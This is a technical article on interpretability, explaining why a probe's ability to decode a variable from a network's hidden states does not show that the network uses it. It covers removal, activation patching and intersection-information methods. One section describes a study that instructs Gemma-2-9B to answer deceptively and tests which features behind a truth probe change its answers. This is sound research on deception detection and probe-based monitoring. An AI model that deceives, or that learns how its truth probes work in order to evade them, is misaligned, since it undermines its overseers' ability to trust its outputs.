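The plain histogram fails badly, while the second method seems almost exact in 13 dimensions, with an error of 0.02 nats. Its error is larger in six dimensions, at 0.18 nats, although the problem should get harder as dimensions are added. The log N cap could explain both 13-dimensional estimates. The slides do not include the arithmetic that follows.

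If every sample falls into its own cell, the estimated entropy depends only on the number of samples, N, and the bin width, Δ:

$$\hat h = \ln N + 13 \ln \Delta$$

The smallest and largest of 10,000 standard Gaussian values are typically about 7.7 apart, so 20 bins are each about 0.385 wide. The formula gives 9.21 − 12.41 = −3.20 nats, almost the same as the histogram's −3.21. The histogram's result therefore contains almost no information about the shape of the distribution.

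For 10 billion samples, ln N is 23.03, and the formula gives 18.43 if the bins are 0.70 standard deviations wide. That width is plausible because twenty such bins span 14 standard deviations. Ten billion standard Gaussian values typically span about 13, and kernel smoothing widens the range.

The kernel density has a cap of its own, because it consists of only 10,000 bumps. If the bumps don't overlap, its entropy is

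$$\ln 10{,}000 + 13\,(1.419 + \ln h)$$

where 1.419 nats is the entropy of a standard Gaussian in one dimension. This equals 18.43 at a bandwidth of 0.49, very close to the 0.5 used for the coverage scores. Overlap between the bumps would lower the value somewhat.

Either cap could therefore have produced the agreement by coincidence. Making the bins or the bumps 10% wider would raise the corresponding cap by 1.24 nats, about 60 times the difference between 18.43 and the theoretical value. Whether this happened depends on the actual bin width and bandwidth. One way to check is to draw 1 billion points instead of 10 billion and keep the same bins. An estimate at the histogram's cap would drop by about 2.3 nats, while a reliable one would hardly change. Repeating the test with a different bandwidth would check the other cap.

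Even an accurate entropy estimate in this test wouldn't validate the coverage scores. Coverage depends on differences between entropies, such as h(F,Z) − h(Z), and small errors in large entropies can produce a large error in the difference. The 0.18 nats missing in six dimensions already amount to 0.26 bits. A better test would use Gaussian data in which one coordinate shares a known amount of information with the other 12.

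### Repeating the measurement

A probe avoids the 13-dimensional density and can be tested on new events. The measurement could be repeated as follows:

1. **Define the population.** Use hits from many simulated events, none of which the network saw in training. Put whole events into the training, validation or test set.
2. **Choose the targets.** Use the direction of the momentum, log p_T, the charge and the production point as separate targets. Separating direction from size avoids the ambiguity of p_x, p_y and p_z.
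3. **Train the probes.** For each continuous target, train a probe that outputs a full probability density, or use bins of fixed width. Calculate the loss on the test events and report the information in bits.
4. **Repeat with the raw input.** Train equally strong probes on r, φ and z. If the latent probe does clearly better, the input probe is too weak or the data has leaked.
5. **Test for particle recognition.** Add the per-particle coin toss described earlier as a target. The information should be zero on new events.
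6. **Compare with a split by hit.** Divide the hits of one event at random between training and testing, and repeat the measurement. The difference from the main result shows how much of the single-event score came from recognising particles.
7. **Estimate the error.** Resample whole test events and recalculate the score from the fixed probe's losses.

Step 7 should not be used with a nearest-neighbour estimator, because resampling creates duplicate points that make the variables look very closely related. In a test by Piras and colleagues with 200 Gaussian samples, resampling made the average KSG estimate wrong by a factor of four.

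The direction should be easy to predict, since it nearly matches the direction of the hit from the centre of the detector. The score for p_T should be small but not zero, because some particles can't reach the outer layers. The charge should score close to zero.

Training a network to recover r, φ and z from the 12 numbers would also test whether the latent space preserves the input's information. If the error is negligible, the latent space contains essentially the same information as the input, so the total information about momentum depends only on the detector and the particles, not on what the network learned. Small probes on the 12 numbers, on the raw coordinates and on an untrained copy of the network would then help show whether training made any target easier to extract.

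Finding a learned representation of p_T requires a network that receives several hits from the same particle. Three points determine a circle, so three hits are enough to measure curvature. Couthures's January slides also describe TrackFormer, a transformer that predicts p_T and p_z from a sequence of hits. It uses separate sets of 20,000 particles for training, validation and testing. The curvature can be calculated from its input, so a high momentum score in one of its hidden layers would be physically plausible.

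## Whether the network uses what can be decoded

F is decodable if a probe can predict it from Z, and the network uses F if its output depends on the part of Z that carries F. A high score, even one well above a carefully chosen floor, doesn't show whether the network uses F. Conditional entropy can't measure use because it depends only on the joint distribution of F and Z, not on the layers after Z.

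### A network with two latent coordinates

Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let a network's latent space be the pair Z = (A, B). The last layer outputs Y = B. If the target variable F is A, then Z determines F, so H(F|Z) = 0 and the uncertainty coefficient is 1. But changing the first coordinate of Z never changes Y. If we rewired the last layer to output A instead, the output would equal F, and the coefficient would still be 1.

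Real networks also keep variables that the current task doesn't need. In one experiment in *What do your logits know?*, three vision-language models were each given an image of simple objects and had to answer in one word whether a particular object, such as a blue sphere, was present. Linear probes on the hidden states could predict most properties of the scene almost perfectly, including the colours of objects that the question never mentioned. One likely reason is that residual connections in these networks add each layer's result to its input instead of replacing the input, so earlier information tends to survive.

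Some of this information reached the logits. The scores for "yes" and "no" carried little of it, but a probe given the scores of more tokens could reliably predict the object's size and material. Whether a network uses the object's size may therefore depend on whether "output" means the one-word answer or the full list of scores, which a researcher has to decide before testing for use.

A probe can also miss information that the output depends on. Let F = A⊕B, the exclusive-or, and let the last layer output Y = F. A linear probe on Z extracts 0 bits about F, as in the parity example. Even a perfect probe extracts 0 bits from either coordinate alone, although flipping A always flips the output.

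### Available and used information

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, propose a measure of use that doesn't require editing the network. In the notation of the earlier sections, they define

$$I_{\text{avail}} = I(F;Z), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(F;Y), \qquad \eta = \frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}$$

The output is a function of Z, so by the data-processing inequality the ratio η lies between 0 and 1. A low ratio is supposed to mean that the latent space contains F but the output does not depend on it.

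Karim and colleagues used prompts that assign a word to a name, such as "apple" to KEY1, and another word to a second name. Filler text follows each assignment, and the prompt ends by asking for the first word. There were about 50 candidate words. In one set of 800 prompts with 256 filler tokens after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B scored the right word highest among the candidates only 25.5% of the time. They then trained a linear probe on the final-layer states that had led the model to choose a wrong candidate. The probe recovered the right word from these states 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

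To convert accuracy into information, they use Fano's inequality. If F has M equally likely values, the output's error rate is ε, and h(ε) is the entropy of a coin with probability ε, then

$$I(F;Y) \ge \log_2 M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log_2(M-1)$$

For an accuracy of 25.5%, this gives at least 0.64 bits out of a possible 5.64. But a lower bound can't show that the model uses little information. If a model always answered with the word after the correct one on a fixed list, it would be wrong every time, but its output would still determine F. Ruling this out requires counting how often each answer is given for each correct word, and 800 prompts are too few for 2,500 combinations. Such a pattern seems unlikely here, since the wrong answer is often the most recently assigned word.

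A more basic problem is that the ratio can't distinguish use from correlation. The table returns to the network with Z = (A, B) and F = A:

| Output | Relation between A and B | Available information (bits) | Used information (bits) | Does flipping A in Z change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Independent | 1 | 0 | Never |
| B | Agree 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 | Never |
| A⊕B | Independent | 1 | 0 | Always |
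| A | Either | 1 | 1 | Always |

In the second row, the output copies B and never depends on A, but the ratio is 0.53 because B predicts A. In the third row, A affects the output on every input, but the ratio is 0 because the exclusive-or alone gives no information about either bit.

Correlation with other variables is less of a concern in the word experiment, because the experimenter chooses the word. If the choice is random, any relation between the word and the output must be an effect of the prompt. Even then, the ratio doesn't show which part of the latent space affects the output. Suppose Z contains two copies of F and the last layer uses only the second. The ratio is 1 and a probe on the first copy predicts F perfectly, but editing that copy doesn't change the output.

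### Intersection information

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. A neuron's activity may reveal what an animal is sensing, but the animal's behaviour may not depend on that activity. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) measures how much of the information that a neural response R carries about a stimulus S also informs the animal's choice C.

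They start from shared information, the information about C that one can get from either S or R:

$$SI(C:\{S;R\}) = \max_{q}\,\big[I_q(S;R) - I_q(S;R|C)\big]$$

The maximum is over all joint distributions q that preserve the observed relation between S and C and the observed relation between R and C. By this definition, S and R can share information about C even if they are independent of each other, which would credit a neuron with using a stimulus that it doesn't encode. Pica and colleagues therefore define the intersection information as the smaller of two shared terms:

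$$I_{\text{II}} = \min\big\{SI(C:\{S;R\}),\; SI(S:\{R;C\})\big\}$$

The second term can't exceed I(S;R), so the intersection information is zero when the response contains no information about the stimulus. It also can't exceed I(R;C) or I(S;C).

Pica and colleagues applied the measure to 299 neurons in rats that were telling textures apart with their whiskers. The timing of the neurons' electrical spikes carried an average of 0.0090 bits about the texture, and their rate carried 0.0085 bits, a difference well within the error. But the intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 bits for rate, roughly 80% and 30% of the texture information. The researchers concluded that spike timing influences the rats' choices more efficiently than spike rate does.

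For a whole layer of a neural network, this measure reduces to the used information of Karim and colleagues. Once Z is known, F adds no information about the output and the output adds none about F, so both shared terms equal I(F;Y). For a single coordinate, the intersection information is more specific, since it can't exceed the information that coordinate carries about F. But it still fails in the second row of the table, where the coordinate A is an exact copy of F and F shares 0.53 bits with the output. The intersection information is also 0.53 bits, even though the output isn't computed from A.

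Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't show whether the recorded neurons pass information on or only correlate with others that do. The rat results are therefore correlational, and they suggest combining the measure with experiments that alter neural activity. Such experiments are much easier in an artificial network, where a researcher can edit any latent value and run the remaining layers.

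### Removing a decoded subspace

One such edit deletes F from the latent space and measures the damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict F from Z.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier reads from every latent vector. For a single direction w, this replaces z with z − (w·z/‖w‖²)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common value.
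4. Run the rest of the network on the edited vectors and compare its output with the original.

Any edit can harm a network, so the experiment included two controls. The first removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The second supplies the true value of F alongside the edited vector and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of F is enough to explain the damage.

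Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's final layer, from which the output step predicts a word. The accuracy of these predictions was 94% before any removal:

| Target | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
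| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The starts and ends of phrases were easy to decode, but removing them did not lower the network's accuracy. The 12 parts of speech were about as easy to decode, and removing them lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across the six targets, probe accuracy and the effect of removal were almost uncorrelated, although six is a small number for such a comparison.

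The evidence that BERT uses dependency labels is weaker than the drop to 7% suggests, because removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. In a second test, Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, and removing either the label information or random directions reduced accuracy from 57% to 4.67%. By their own rule, equal drops are no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

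Even if removing a property from one layer doesn't reduce accuracy, the network may still use that property in other layers. With the word hidden, removing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers did reduce accuracy, so BERT may use them before the final layer.

Removing F can also damage features that are merely correlated with it. Suppose the latent space contains only B, a feature that agrees with F 90% of the time, and the network outputs B. A probe predicts F with 90% accuracy, removing F deletes B, and the output's accuracy falls to chance. We would wrongly conclude that the network uses F, when it uses only B. Giving F back and retraining the output layer would partly reveal the mistake, because the layer could recover B only 90% of the time. In BERT, this control fully restored accuracy for the 12 parts of speech but only raised it to 74% for dependency labels, so removing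 the dependency labels had also removed other information.

Removal can also leave nonlinear traces of F behind. If F is A⊕B, no linear classifier can predict it, so the procedure stops without removing anything and the output doesn't change, even if the network computes F from A and B in the next layer. Such traces may have survived in BERT. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, later layers recovered much of it, and probes on those layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Some of the recovered information could also have come from BERT's special tokens, which the procedure left unedited. A small effect of removal is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a variable.

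### Swapping activations

Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, replaces part of one input's latent vector with values from another input:

1. Choose a source input and a target input that differ in F and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the network on both and record their latent vectors.
3. Replace the chosen part of the target's vector with the same part of the source's.
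4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the output moves towards the source's output.

This method doesn't need a probe, so it can detect the use of information that a probe would miss. Karim and colleagues used it to find where the models went wrong in the word task, copying values from runs with the right answer into runs with a wrong one. In three families of models, late attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, tended to restore the right word, while the late layers that process each position separately tended to push the answer towards a wrong one.

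The main objection to a swap is that it can put the network into a state it never otherwise reaches. Suppose two latent coordinates store an angle as its cosine and sine. The source's angle is 0°, stored as (1, 0), and the target's is 90°, stored as (0, 1). Swapping only the source's first coordinate into the target gives (1, 1), which isn't the cosine and sine of any angle. The later layers still produce an output, but they were never trained on such a vector. A change in the output may therefore reflect how the network handles unfamiliar vectors rather than how it normally uses the angle. Removal raises the same concern, because it sets part of the vector to zero whether or not zero is a normal value there.

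Swapping the entire layer avoids impossible states but is uninformative, because the output then has to match the source input's. A researcher can instead check how far the edited vector lies from real ones, and also swap between inputs that have the same value of F. If these swaps change the output as much as swaps between inputs with different values of F, the effect doesn't come from F.

If swapping part of Z doesn't change the output, the network may still use that part, because Z may hold other copies of the same information. Suppose Z contains three copies of F and the output is their majority vote. Swapping any one copy never changes the output, although the network uses all three.

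### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with swaps in a vision transformer that counts one to ten black shapes in an image. The network has 12 layers and counted the shapes correctly in every test image. It computes a vector for each patch of the image and one extra vector, the CLS token, which summarises the image for the final classifier.

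In one test, Huang and Chang used two images with a shape in the same place, one of which also contained a second shape. They took the first shape's vector from the network's middle layers for the two-shape image and put it into the same layers for the one-shape image. The network's count changed from 1 to 2, although the swap hadn't added a shape. The reverse swap changed the count from 2 to 1. The vector at the first shape's position therefore carried information about the rest of the image.

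| Vector | Depth | Accuracy of a linear probe for the count | Did swapping it transfer the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Middle layers | Low but rising | Yes |
| Shape | Final layers | Above 90% | No |
| CLS token | Middle layers | Above 90% | No |
| CLS token | Final layers | Above 90% | Yes |

The right-hand column lists causal findings, while the probe accuracies are correlational. In three of the four rows, the accuracy would poorly predict the effect of the swap.

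The low accuracy in the middle layers may partly reflect a weak probe. Huang and Chang trained it on 750 of their 1,000 images, and each vector has 768 coordinates. But other swaps suggest the count in these vectors was itself imprecise. When Huang and Chang moved one shape's vector from a three-shape image into a one-shape image, the prediction rose to 2 but never to 3.

The architecture partly explains the result for shapes in the final layers. The standard classifier reads only the CLS token, so changes to the other vectors after the last attention step cannot affect the output. Huang and Chang suggest that the CLS token lacks influence in the middle layers because later layers are still adding new information from the patches to it, which could overwrite whatever a swap had put there. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, but they tested all of them on a single trained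 network.

### Matching brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses a task whose correct solution is known. Two-layer networks learned to complete sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), with 20 to 40 types of bracket. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

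Probes could predict the nesting depth at each position and the distance between brackets in the nested structure. Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions these probes used. In the harder versions of the task, removing depth had no effect on accuracy, although the probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Removing a few directions for distance also had almost no effect on accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it substantially.

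They also edited the attention weights, which determine how much information each position takes from every other position. In the second layer, a closing bracket put about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking this connection lowered accuracy by 0.967 on brackets at least ten positions apart, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. In a swapping experiment, copying in values from a correct run restored none of the accuracy when done before the second layer's attention step and all of it when done after.

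The attention result is strong causal evidence that the networks find the matching bracket this way. The evidence that they don't use depth and distance is weaker. The probes read these variables after the second layer, when the attention step has already found the matching bracket, so removing them there can't show whether that step relied on them. Sharma and colleagues also edited the vectors from which the network computes its attention weights, and the results suggest that this computation uses the decoded directions. The networks may therefore use depth and distance to find the matching bracket, even if they don't need them in the final state.

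The same design gave a similar result for a simple language task, in which a verb had to agree with its subject despite other nouns in between. Blocking the connection from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The network in the fourth run had presumably learned another solution.

### The features behind a truth probe

The output may depend on only part of the direction that a probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a published probe for whether a statement is true. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, then had it answer "True" or "False".

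They split the hidden state into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a small selection of learned directions, called features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, and the probe's weights are w, then

$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features in two ways, by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then subtracted groups of features from the hidden state and counted how often the answer changed:

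| Features removed | Answers changed, 16 features | Answers changed, 28 features on held-out statements |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe ranking | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Removing 54 of the features that ranked high on both lists changed 27% of the answers.

Because an edit may simply break the network, they checked that every answer was still "True" or "False". Removing the shared features also took away only 5.7% of the hidden state's length on average and changed the next-token probabilities only slightly. These checks make general damage an unlikely explanation, but they can't establish that the edited states were normal.

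The features high in both rankings were bound to have an advantage, because one ranking had selected them for their effect on the answer. The features that ranked high only for the probe still changed six to eight times as many answers as random features did. On held-out statements, the difference between the two high-ranking groups was fairly small.

The probe ranking was weak partly because it ignored how active each feature was. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's score, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. The probe was therefore useful for finding the causal features once the researchers took activity into account.

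It's also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a truth signal, but removing features that make the model more likely to say "True" whatever the statement could produce the same pattern.

### Readable and steerable during training

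Xun (2026) claims in *Lagged Coupling* that variables become readable in a network before they causally affect its output. The study covers six Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. At each point, Xun trained a linear probe, added a unit-length step in the probe's direction to the hidden state, and measured the change in the score of the right answer. For comparison, Xun also added steps of the same length in random directions.

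The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from the earliest point, training step 1,000. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.524 at first to 0.909 at the end. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, moving along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving in a random one. Four of the other five effects were harmful, all four within the first 2,000 steps. With a threshold of two standard deviations, chance alone would produce about two effects, harmful or helpful, in 48 combinations.

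These results support a gap between reading and steering, but not the order given in the paper's title, because steering still had no clear effect in any model by the end of training. By this test, the probe directions never became causal. Xun set two hypotheses in advance about how the timing depends on model size and training, and the results for both were indeterminate. A replication on two OLMo-2 models was weak.

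The models clearly use the target variable by the end, since their answers reflect it. The steering experiment therefore shows that the probe's direction is the wrong one to push. This can easily happen. Suppose one latent coordinate is F + N and the other is N, where F is the target variable and N is noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers F exactly. If the network's output is the sum of the two coordinates, F + 2N, it depends on F. But a step in the probe's direction raises the first coordinate and lowers the second by the same amount, so the output doesn't change.

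*Learning to Read Out* offers a partial explanation for why the models' own answers lag behind probes. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly by step 512 whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The output step is still learning at this stage. The paper tested its role by training small models that differed only in how fast the output step learned. The slower it learned, the larger the early gap between a probe and the model's own predictions. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate.

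This is causal evidence about training, because the researchers changed the learning rate themselves. But it comes from one run per setting, in models with only 31 million parameters, and it doesn't explain why Xun's steering failed at the end of training.

### What a low score rules out

For some purposes, it is enough that a variable can be decoded. A monitor that reads a variable from a network's hidden states can work even if the network ignores that variable, as long as the relation between the hidden states and the variable stays the same. Researchers can also use high probe scores to decide where to try a removal experiment, since there is nothing to remove where no probe succeeds.

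A low score can give a firmer conclusion about the network. By the data-processing inequality, the later layers can't pass on information that they never receive. If F is a fair coin flip and Z carries at most 0.1 bits about it, then by Fano's inequality nothing computed from Z can predict F correctly more than 68% of the time.

This argument requires an upper limit on the information in Z, and a probe gives only a lower limit. The layer's design can set an upper limit, for instance if the layer has few possible values or a known amount of added noise. Otherwise, the best evidence is that several strong probes fail on Z, that their learning curves have levelled off, and that the same probes succeed on the raw input.

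Z must also include everything that the later layers receive. The 12 numbers of the tracking network meet this condition because they are the network's output. So does the latent space of the dark-matter network, whose decoder receives nothing else about the halo. A single token's vector in a transformer doesn't meet it, because later attention steps can draw the same information from other positions. In the counting network, the count could still reach the output through the patches even if the CLS token had a low score in an early layer. To rule out a variable at some depth of a transformer, a researcher has to score the vectors at all positions together.

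Even if a complete layer scores zero for F, the output can still depend on F, because the score limits only how well the output can predict F. If the layer stores only the exclusive-or of F and an independent fair bit B, its score for F is zero, but flipping F in the input flips Z and any output that copies Z. Scoring F again with B known, as described earlier for correlated targets, reveals this dependence.
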